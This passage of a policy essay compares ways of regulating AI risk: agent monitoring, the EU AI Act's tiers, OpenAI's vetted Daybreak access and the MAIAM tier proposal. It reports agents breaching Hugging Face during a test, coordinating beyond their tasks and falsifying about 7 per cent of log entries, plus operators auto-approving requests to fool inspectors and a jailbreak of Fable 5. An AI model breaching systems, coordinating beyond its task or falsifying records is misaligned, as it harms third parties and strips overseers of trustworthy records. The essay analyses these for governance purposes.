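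Monitoring lets a project like Bun run without constant approvals. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is for the August system, after the company had studied the incident, so the system available in July may have done worse. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

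### How an inspector could check

A chemical inspector can measure a 100-litre reaction vessel, and its owner cannot easily swap it out on the morning of the visit. But an agent's permission level may be a single setting, which an operator can switch from "ask before acting" to "never ask" in a second and switch back before an inspector arrives. The operator can also leave the setting on "ask before acting" and write a short program that approves every request, so the records contain an approval for each step even though nobody read the requests.

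Records would help more if someone other than the operator kept them. The developer of a hosted model could require approvals on its own servers, and inspectors could check there for signs that approvals were automated, such as thousands that each took a fraction of a second. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's level of autonomy. An inspector could use a certificate to see which level to expect, but would still have to find out whether the operator had kept to it. With open weights, the operator controls the model, the settings and the records, so a routine inspection would yield little reliable evidence.

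Capable agents may also alter the records. METR found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. All the cases it saw were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Reading the records is also expensive. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, to study a single incident.

Companies' own promises do not fill the gap. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that developers publish different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases such as "as appropriate" in company frameworks limit what regulators can verify, and that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped".

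A government could instead make operators responsible for whatever their agents do, at any setting. This would give operators a reason to supervise, but enforcement would usually begin after the damage, as it does with chlorine under the general purpose criterion.

### Autonomy as a multiplier

Autonomy is somewhat easier to rank if it only multiplies other hazards and is not a hazard by itself. An agent that corrects spelling can run unsupervised for a year without endangering anyone. In a hypothetical example, two companies each run 10,000 tasks, one task in 1,000 goes wrong, and a supervisor catches 90 per cent of the failures.

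| Agent | Damage per failure | Loss without supervision | Loss with supervision | Saved by supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling | $10 | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| Tests networks for flaws | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $9 million |

Both agents have the same permission, and supervision cuts the losses from each to a tenth. But supervision would be a waste of money for the first company and worthwhile for the second. A separate tier for autonomy would treat both agents alike. A government that used autonomy as a multiplier would start with how dangerous the agent's capabilities are and require more supervision for more dangerous ones. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cybersecurity already combine hazard and autonomy, because they include doing dangerous work without human help.

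The July intrusion mostly supports this view. Agents with the same persistence but no hacking skill could not have broken into Hugging Face. However, METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Their freedom to act increased what they could do, and multiplying one agent's hazard by its autonomy would not have captured that increase.

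An agent can also do serious damage without any dangerous skill. If a hospital lets one tidy its files without approval, a simple mistake could wipe the appointment list. The hazard comes from the access the hospital has given it, so a multiplier applied only to dangerous capabilities would give a score of zero.

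## The EU AI Act: ranking by use instead of capability

The same file-tidying mistake might delete only a few photographs for a home user but would wipe out a hospital's appointment list. The European Union's AI Act is the largest law based on this difference in harm. It sets most duties by what people use an AI system for, so tools built on one model can fall into several tiers.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It binds companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention exists because of military use.

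### The four tiers

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes four classes of AI system: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. Article 5 bans the practices in the top class. The law's current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes bans on:

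- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting;
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
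- inferring the emotions of workers or students from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims.

A fairly simple program could carry out several of these practices. A ranking by capability would put such a program in a low tier, but the EU bans the practices because of what they do to people's rights.

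A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The entries within each area are narrow. The insurance entry, for example, covers life and health policies but not car insurance.

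The company that develops a high-risk system, which the Act calls the provider, has to manage its risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the rules. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. It must then document that judgement before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified this registration.

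In the transparency class, companies must tell people they are dealing with an AI and disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). Most other uses carry few or no duties.

An AI system's risk tier under the Act depends largely on its "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents.

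### One model in a call centre

Suppose a call centre builds three tools on the same general-purpose model, which can handle both text and speech.

| Use | Tier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions about deliveries | Transparency risk | The customers must know they are talking to an AI |
| Ranking job applicants | High risk | The tool must meet the requirements for high-risk systems |
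| Judging from employees' voices how angry they are | Unacceptable risk | Nobody may sell or use the tool for this |

If the company used the anger detector on its customers, the tool would move from the banned class to the high-risk one, even though its ability to detect anger in a voice would be the same. The ban covers only workplaces and schools, while Annex III covers emotion recognition elsewhere.

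The company could meanwhile keep using the model to translate letters. The US export order of June 2026 stopped translation along with every other use, because it applied to Fable 5 as a whole. A rule about uses avoids that problem as long as someone knows how the model is being used.

### Article 7 as a set of listing criteria

Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove uses in Annex III without a new law. It may add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as great a risk as a use already on the list. The chemical guidelines have no such general benchmark, although a chemical's resemblance to one already on Schedule 1 can count towards listing it there.

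To judge the risk, the Commission must consider the factors in Article 7, including the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes, and the harm it has caused or could cause. It must also consider how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, and how large and likely the benefits are. The Commission has some discretion as long as it takes these factors into account, much as members of the chemical treaty do.

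| Factor | Article 7 of the AI Act | Chemical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Past harm | Harm already caused by the system's use | Record as a weapon |
| Possible harm | Effects on health, safety and fundamental rights | Toxicity and place in making a weapon |
| Reversibility | A factor in its own right | No such factor |
| Extent of use | Wider use exposes more people | Large commercial production points to a lower schedule |
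| Benefit | A factor in its own right | Counted only through legitimate use |

The article doesn't specify whether wide use counts for or against adding a tool to the list, but its purpose is to assess a risk of harm, and wider use generally means more people harmed. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one in 100 qualified applicants harms 10 people if it screens 1,000 qualified applicants and 10,000 if it screens a million. Wide use therefore strengthens the case for listing a tool.

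The chemical guidelines treat the volume of legitimate use as a reason for lighter controls. They use it to measure both how many people handle a substance and how much society would lose by restricting it, while Article 7 considers the two separately. Even if a tool that helps doctors read scans had the same number of users as one that helps landlords reject tenants, the Commission could give the doctors' tool more credit for its benefits.

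Article 7 doesn't weight its factors either, but disagreements over weighting matter less than they would under the chemical treaty. Companies may continue a use that is listed as high-risk, with added paperwork and supervision, whereas listing a chemical on Schedule 1 would close down most of its market.

### How the Commission has applied the criteria

In May 2026 the Commission published its first review of the two lists. It had consulted member states and received 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others. Around 20 per cent of respondents wanted additions to the high-risk list, and just over 10 per cent wanted more bans. The Commission also studied a database, drawn mostly from news reports, that recorded 3,791 AI incidents between January 2024 and May 2025.

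Several suggestions failed for lack of recorded harm. The Commission found limited evidence of high risk, and no incidents, from AI that helps people teach themselves. It concluded that in most cases the risk did not match that of the listed uses. It also found little evidence to justify listing AI that helps officials decide on driving or firearms licences.

Chatbots that offer emotional support raised a different problem. One member state and several other respondents were worried about them, but the Commission thought most of these chatbots fitted none of the listed uses. It decided to collect more evidence and noted that the bans on manipulation might already cover the worst ones. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas, and it does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028. Adding a dangerous new use outside them would require a new law.

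One government suggested a ban much more closely related to software skill, covering AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure or compromise databases. The Commission replied that other EU laws, such as the directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the danger sufficiently, but it flagged the idea for further monitoring.

The word "intended" would have severely limited the ban. A criminal who sold a malware generator would have broken it, but OpenAI does not sell Astra for writing malware, so the ban would not have covered Astra's ability to write exploits.

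### Why general-purpose models have their own rules

The original proposal for the Act sorted systems by use. While legislators were negotiating, ChatGPT brought general-purpose models to a mass public. These models had no single use to sort them by, and their developers did not decide what other companies would build on them.

The legislators therefore added separate rules for the models themselves. Developers of every general-purpose model have some duties, though developers of certain open models are exempt from part of them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the models from theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

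The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The model may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If its developer doubled the amount of text, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

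The Commission must update the 10²⁵ threshold when technology changes, for instance when better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the threshold is under review.

The definition of high-impact capabilities shifts automatically as AI improves, because models are judged against the best ones available. A European Commission guide describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time". The definition therefore resembles a measure of uplift whose baseline is the current frontier. A model that could help with a serious attack this year will be no safer in two years, but by then it may no longer match the most advanced models. The computing threshold and the Commission's power to designate models reduce this problem, since neither depends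 only on a comparison with the frontier.

The Act therefore ranks systems and models separately. The call centre's delivery chatbot is in a light tier because of its use, but it may run on a model whose developer has the heaviest duties. The call centre has to tell customers they are talking to an AI, and the model's developer has to test the model and report serious incidents.

### What 10,000 business users change

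Annex III lists uses, while Annex XIII lists the criteria by which the Commission decides whether to designate a model. These criteria include the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test performance, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

Two of the criteria in the annex, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, concern popularity: the number of registered end users, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market "due to its reach". The law presumes such an impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

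The presumption settles only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the others before it designates the model. Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the law, calls for "an overall assessment". A modest translation model with 10,000 business customers would meet the criterion for reach but would not automatically count as a systemic risk.

The threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU is low for a leading developer. OpenAI would reach it if only 0.4 per cent of the 2.5 million businesses that use its products were registered users in the EU. Developers of open-weight models may never be counted as reaching it, because people can download and run these models without registering.

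Wide use therefore counts towards a higher tier for AI models in the EU and a lower tier for chemicals under the Convention. This makes sense because Schedule 1 restricts who can buy a chemical, while the EU's systemic-risk duties fall on the developer and leave its customers free to keep using the model. Wide use is a reason for caution in restricting users, but it also means the developer has more money for testing and more people to protect.

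The number of users is a better guide to some dangers than to others. If a model gives biased advice or spreads a false claim, the damage tends to grow with its audience. But an attack on a power grid may need only one skilled user. A developer could offer a very capable hacking model to 50 security firms, far too few to trigger the Act's presumption about reach, and the model could still cause a disaster if somebody stole it. The Commission would have to rely on capabilities or computing power to put that model in the upper class.

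### The argument that safety depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, 2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may be an ordinary note about a project deadline. The harmful part is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A developer could keep its model from writing any phishing emails only by blocking it from writing emails at all.

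They find the same difficulty in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about general laboratory work. It also arises with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

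They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Engineers already judge many other technologies in context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on the model itself, such as testing whether it can evade human control.

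Rules on use appeal to regulators because they can protect job applicants without limiting what programmers or translators do with the same model. Regulators no longer have to weigh the commercial-use criterion against the hazard, because the harmful use and the ordinary use are separate entries.

### When nobody declares the use

That separation works for companies that describe their products honestly. A hiring tool has a provider, a manual and paying customers, so a regulator can find out what it is for. But a criminal who wants help with an attack will not tell a regulator so. The phishing example therefore counts against rules on use as well as against safeguards in models, since an official who reads only the developer's manual has even less information about a user's purpose than the model receives.

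Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer. A developer that hosts its own model can examine an account's activity afterwards. The account may have made hundreds of requests, which together reveal more than any single one, and investigators may be able to compare them with a real attack. They consider this far easier than building a model that recognises bad intentions, and suggest that the risk of prosecution could deter some attackers. They acknowledge that this advantage is limited to hosted models.

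Reviewing an account's past activity also means that the harm may already have happened. The general purpose criterion in the chemical treaty has the same limitation. Catching the criminal later may be good enough for a fraud that costs a few thousand dollars, but it is a poor substitute for preventing the release of a pathogen.

Developers also cannot see every use, because many customers reach a model through another company's product. The Act therefore gives duties to companies further along the chain. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. If the call centre started ranking job applicants with a chatbot that its developer had sold for answering customers, the call centre would have to meet the high-risk requirements. This approach works well for businesses that regulators can find and fine, but it does little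 about anonymous users.

Ranking by use is also harder for agents, because an agent can depart from its declared use without anyone choosing a new one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer's internal test would therefore usually fall outside the use tiers, even if the agents taking it could attack other companies.

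Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that many proposals for regulation fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. The exemption for testing is an example of this. Rules modelled on product safety focus on the product that reaches customers, but an agent may do damage before there is a product.

Defenders of the Act can reasonably reply that it also has rules on models. The European Commission explains that an AI agent's intended use determines whether it is classified as high-risk, but that the underlying model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating the model as a systemic risk. Because autonomy and tool use are properties of the model and the software around it, this reply implies that rules on use are not enough by themselves.

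### Where a rule about the model makes sense

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts many of their points. But it argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and think models should refuse to produce it. They treat non-consensual sexual images of adults differently, because a model cannot know whether someone has consented. The only complete safeguard is to refuse all sexual images of adults. They consider that trade-off worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

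The deciding factor in that comparison is how much legitimate use the refusal would prevent. This is close to the chemical treaty's commercial-use criterion, even though the essay was arguing against ranking models at all. A safeguard in the model does little harm when few people need the blocked help for lawful work. Refusing to help with emails or ordinary programming would block too much lawful work, so defenders there have to rely more on spam filters, software updates and the police.

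Some of the essay's evidence is now out of date. It includes a 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. In tests since then, Claude Mythos Preview and Astra have carried out complex attacks by themselves. Both are hosted models, so these results do not directly refute a claim about open ones, but they make it harder to assume that defences outside the model will keep up.

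Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for tests that would give early warning when AI could automate a complex chain of attack. AISI's results for Mythos Preview are such a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context still holds, because Astra cannot verify whose code it is examining. But a wrong guess by the model can now do much more damage than a persuasive email.

### The new ban on sexual images

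In July 2026 the EU combined the two approaches in law. The Digital Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, had alarmed legislators.

For a person or company using an AI system, the ban depends on purpose. Anyone who deliberately makes such images breaks the law, even if the system was lawful to sell, but using a badly protected system for ordinary pictures does not break it.

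For the company supplying the system, purpose is only one of two tests. A system is illegal to sell if producing the banned material is what it is for. It is also illegal if three conditions hold together:

- the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the banned output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible;
- a user can obtain that output without significant technical modification;
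- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct known misuse.

A company can therefore sell a general image generator capable of producing the material, provided its safeguards are adequate. According to the law's introduction, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images, and safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking its output and detecting abusive accounts.

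This rule ranks a model together with its safeguards, which would have suited Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also takes account of misuse that the developer never intended, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by stating in the manual that the model is not for nude images.

A legislature could apply the same formula to cyberattacks. A model able to write exploits would be lawful to sell only with safeguards that reliably stopped it from writing them for unauthorised users. But those safeguards would also hinder lawful users. An image generator can refuse every realistic nude and lose few customers, whereas Astra's ordinary safeguards get in the way of penetration testers. "Reasonable and adequate" would need a looser meaning for software, or the rule would need exceptions for people with permission to attack a system.

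The formula also fits open-weight models awkwardly. When the law asks companies to correct misuse, it allows for differences in how they release their systems and mentions open-source releases, but companies cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

### The position in late 2026

The EU AI Act's rules take effect at different times. The original bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since August 2026. The Commission also gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the duties for those models began. The Star reported that penalties under the Act can reach 7 per cent of a company's global turnover.

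| Rules | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the December 2026 date. The National Law Review reported that the high-risk rules for Annex III had been due in August 2026. Legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made it harder than expected for companies to comply.

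Although the Act is based on use, the delay means that through most of 2027 developers of the most capable models will have duties because of their models' capabilities or reach, while the high-risk rules for hiring, education and credit will not yet apply. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to some of these uses.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The office also has exclusive power, refined by the Omnibus, over systems that a company builds on its own model or one from its corporate group, except where a specialist national regulator is responsible. OpenAI's chatbot would normally come under the AI Office, while a bank that built a lending tool on OpenAI's model would answer to a national authority. If the tool treated borrowers unfairly because of a fault in the model, the two regulators would have to work out which company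 should fix it.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin get a further concession. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' design changes significantly. A private recruitment firm could introduce a tool in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it avoided such a change. Regulators may find it hard to judge whether the design has changed significantly if the tool runs on a general-purpose model that its developer replaces every few months, because the model that ranks the applicants could change completely while the hiring software stayed the same.

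## GPT-6 Astra and the MAIAM proposal: ranking by who gets access

Rules on use work badly when people hide what they are doing. A company that hosts its own model can instead check who its users are. Under vetted access, anyone can use the model, but the company gives its most dangerous help only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The company then doesn't have to assign the capability itself to a tier. If a penetration tester and a criminal type the same request, the company can help the tester and refuse the criminal, provided it can tell them apart.

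### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. The public version can review code for security flaws and write patches. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that it refuses more advanced tasks, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real.

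The first Daybreak organisations also started with the full safeguards, which OpenAI planned to relax for approved defenders over the following weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that only certain partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

Daybreak's two tiers, Blue and Red, date from August. Many defenders were then finding that leading models refused a lot of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also has a stricter setting for accounts it distrusts, so it now sorts users into four groups:

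| Group | Members | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk accounts | Users whose accounts OpenAI assesses as risky | A setting that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses |
| Standard | Other customers | Code review and patches, but no working exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General-purpose models with fewer refusals, for finding flaws, analysing malware and testing patches |
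| Daybreak Red | Approved specialists | Models trained for cybersecurity, for developing exploits and red teaming |

One of OpenAI's internal tests shows how much Blue and Red differ. It includes requests to link several exploits together, bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests under standard safeguards and 2 per cent through Blue, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for Red customers, completed 95 per cent. Blue matters more for routine defence. With it, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analysing and patching flaws.

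### Who qualifies and how OpenAI checks them

Organisations can apply to Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and ask for access. OpenAI also requires legal attestations, limits members to approved uses and monitors their activity, according to Business Standard. Members of Blue get only standard access until they turn on extra account security. Without it, anyone who stole a member's password would also get that member's approved access.

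A separate programme for biology admits only organisations, after OpenAI has checked them and their proposed use. The programmes probably differ because many security researchers are freelancers, while most biologists need an employer's laboratory. Neither programme permits the highest-risk kinds of help.

Vetting people when they join makes misuse rarer, but OpenAI also has to monitor accounts to catch the rest. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals use Daybreak. Suppose there are 5,000 accounts, and each year one in 1,000 falls into the wrong hands through theft or a dishonest employee. That would average five accounts a year, with an over 99 per cent chance of at least one. When an account looks suspicious, OpenAI may review it, move it to a stricter setting, or suspend it.

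### Changes since October 2026

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a stronger specialist model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, giving it first to a limited number of Red customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says the model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra does not refuse. OpenAI added identity and account security requirements, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

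A week later OpenAI was also offering Daybreak Red Team, a service in early access. Its agents look for ways to attack a customer's web application, then test whether a patch blocks the attack. OpenAI says it controls which applications the agents can reach, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Access therefore depends on the target as well as the user. Checking the tester's identity cannot establish that the network's owner has agreed to a penetration test, but limiting the agents to agreed targets comes closer to doing so.

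### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sorts its users similarly with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Only the safeguards keep Fable's customers from using Mythos's abilities, so one reported jailbreak could lead to the June 2026 export order.

Astra's public and Blue versions have the same weakness, because they too are one model with different safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber had its own training, so if OpenAI's comparison is right, someone who got past all of Astra's safeguards would still lack some of what Red customers have. A separate model makes a firmer boundary between tiers, but it gives the developer a second dangerous set of weights to protect from theft. It also does nothing about the abilities Astra already has, which OpenAI rates as Critical.

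### How the Convention controls people and places

The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts who can have a chemical and where. Its controls have rough equivalents in Daybreak:

| Control | Chemical Weapons Convention | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about use | The receiving government certifies the end use of Schedule 3 chemicals sold to a non-member | The customer makes a legal attestation |
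| Approved holders | One small-scale Schedule 1 facility per country, plus a few other approved sites | Thousands of approved professionals |
| Passing it on | A country that receives a Schedule 1 chemical may not send it to another | Partner firms may build the models into their own products |
| Later checks | Inspectors visit and install instruments | OpenAI monitors requests and can end access |
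| Who approves | Governments, under shared rules | OpenAI |

A government that issues an end-use certificate risks its reputation if the promise is broken. A legal attestation gives OpenAI grounds to sue or expel a customer who lied, but that is unlikely to worry a criminal using a false name.

The rules on passing things on are opposite. Daybreak's partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare, which use the models to protect their own customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Companies that would never apply for access themselves can therefore benefit, but OpenAI may depend on a partner to know who the final user is. Companies that connect their software to OpenAI's models through its API can label each end user's requests, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole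 company.

OpenAI can withdraw access more easily than chemical inspectors can, because a Daybreak member never holds the model, whereas a laboratory that loses its licence still has its sarin. But the member keeps whatever the model has already produced, and an exploit keeps working until someone fixes the flaw.

### MAIAM's three tiers

Daybreak and Glasswing are company programmes. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a public version that would cover every developer. They separate how capable an AI system may become from who may obtain it, and argue that access should narrow as capability and risk rise. Their tiers are named after purposes:

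| | Tier 1: learning | Tier 2: exploration | Tier 3: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and training | Research, development and business | The most demanding and consequential work |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below frontier thresholds | At or near the frontier |
| Access | Broad, and anonymous if users wish | Registration and identity checks that tighten with capability | Vetted organisations and purposes |
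| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Never public |
| Records | None needed | Identified users and recorded use | Full identity checks and logs |

Above Tier 3 is a ceiling, the Capability Boundary. Nobody should build or deploy a system beyond it, whoever the users would be.

A regulator would assign a system's tier along four axes:

- capability, estimated from training computation, benchmarks and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities;
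- autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 4;
- domain consequence, which raises the tier for fields such as biological design, aviation and critical infrastructure;
- usage and safety, meaning the purpose for which the developer offers the system and the evidence that it behaves safely.

The autonomy scale has five steps:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only responds to prompts |
| 1 | Uses tools within a single turn, with a person's confirmation |
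| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Works for long periods with authority to act on outside systems |
| 4 | Can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed |

Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone suggests Tier 2. The scale mixes what operators permit, as in the checkpoints at level 2, with what an agent can do, as at level 4. The five user roles that Feng and colleagues propose describe only what operators permit.

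The highest tier on any axis decides the result:

T = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, domain tier, usage and safety tier)

A system with tiers of 1, 1, 3 and 1 therefore goes in Tier 3. Averaging the four would give 1.5, and a tool for designing pathogens could end up with light controls just because it never acts alone. Taking the maximum prevents this. It also stops a developer from lowering a system's tier by calling it educational, because a declared purpose can only raise the tier.

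### A coding agent and a tutoring model

Two invented systems serve as examples. One is a coding agent that customers leave running for hours, with permission to change live software. The other is a small model that explains fractions to schoolchildren.

| Axis | Coding agent | Tutoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tier 2, or Tier 3 if it passes a cyber threshold | Tier 1 |
| Autonomy | Level 3, so Tier 3 | Level 0, so Tier 1 |
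| Domain consequence | Tier 2, for general software | Tier 1 |
| Usage and safety | Tier 3, because its developer offers it for autonomous work | Tier 1 |
| Result | Tier 3 | Tier 1 |

The coding agent's autonomy alone would put it in Tier 3, even if it had no special skill at hacking. Requiring a person's approval at checkpoints would bring it down to level 2. If the developer also stopped offering it for autonomous work, it could go in Tier 2, as long as it stayed below the cyber threshold.

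Toh and Jain want the line between Tiers 2 and 3 to be consistent with companies' own capability thresholds. OpenAI treats even GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of its GPT-6 models, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. If regulators put the line at High, Luna would be in Tier 3 along with Astra. So would nearly every capable general-purpose agent, because of either its skills or its autonomy.

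The tutoring model stays in Tier 1 only because it is small. If a school built the same tutor on Astra, the model's capability would put it in Tier 3, and the school would need vetted access even though it was still teaching children fractions. Toh and Jain would answer that the school should use a smaller model, which they think provides most of the educational value. That is reasonable for teaching fractions, but less so for a small business that relies on Astra to write its software, because a Tier 2 model may not be good enough.

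Safeguards would not move Astra out of Tier 3 either. Under MAIAM, a system that proves safe receives the broadest access its tier permits, but the other axes still set the minimum tier. A regulator who tested the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would probably put both in Tier 3 and take Fable off general sale. MAIAM restricts the whole system, as the June order did, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict certain kinds of help and leave the rest of the model open to the public.

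### The formula for access

Toh and Jain also express the proposal mathematically. They let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). The Accessibility Boundary, B, is the most access a regulator should allow:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

Here C is capability, A is autonomy, D is domain consequence and S is usage and safety. B must never rise when C, A or D rises, and it must never fall when demonstrated safety improves. B reaches zero at the Capability Boundary.

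The regulator can find B by choosing the largest X that keeps expected risk within a set tolerance. Suppose, for simplicity, that risk equals hazard times X and the regulator tolerates 10 units of risk. A tutoring model with a hazard of 5 could have X = 1, because its risk would be 5. A coding agent with a hazard of 100 would be limited to X = 0.1.

An official could not do much with that 0.1, because it might mean access for a tenth of the public or for everyone under tight monitoring, and these would produce very different risks. The formula makes the direction of the policy clear enough, but officials would still have to choose the access conditions.

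It also contains no term for legitimate use, so two systems with the same hazard would get the same access even if one had a hundred users and the other a hundred million. MAIAM assigns tiers by hazard, even where that restricts commercial use. Toh and Jain try to limit the effect on legitimate users by keeping Tier 2 broad, which helps only if Tier 2 models can do the work those users need.

### Who decides who is trusted

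Under Daybreak, OpenAI judges applicants who may also be paying customers, competitors or critics, so it has commercial reasons to approve some and reject others. Governments have different biases. A government that approves each customer can favour its allies or punish a company it dislikes, and a firm that loses access may never learn why. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, it warned that government-limited release should not become the norm.

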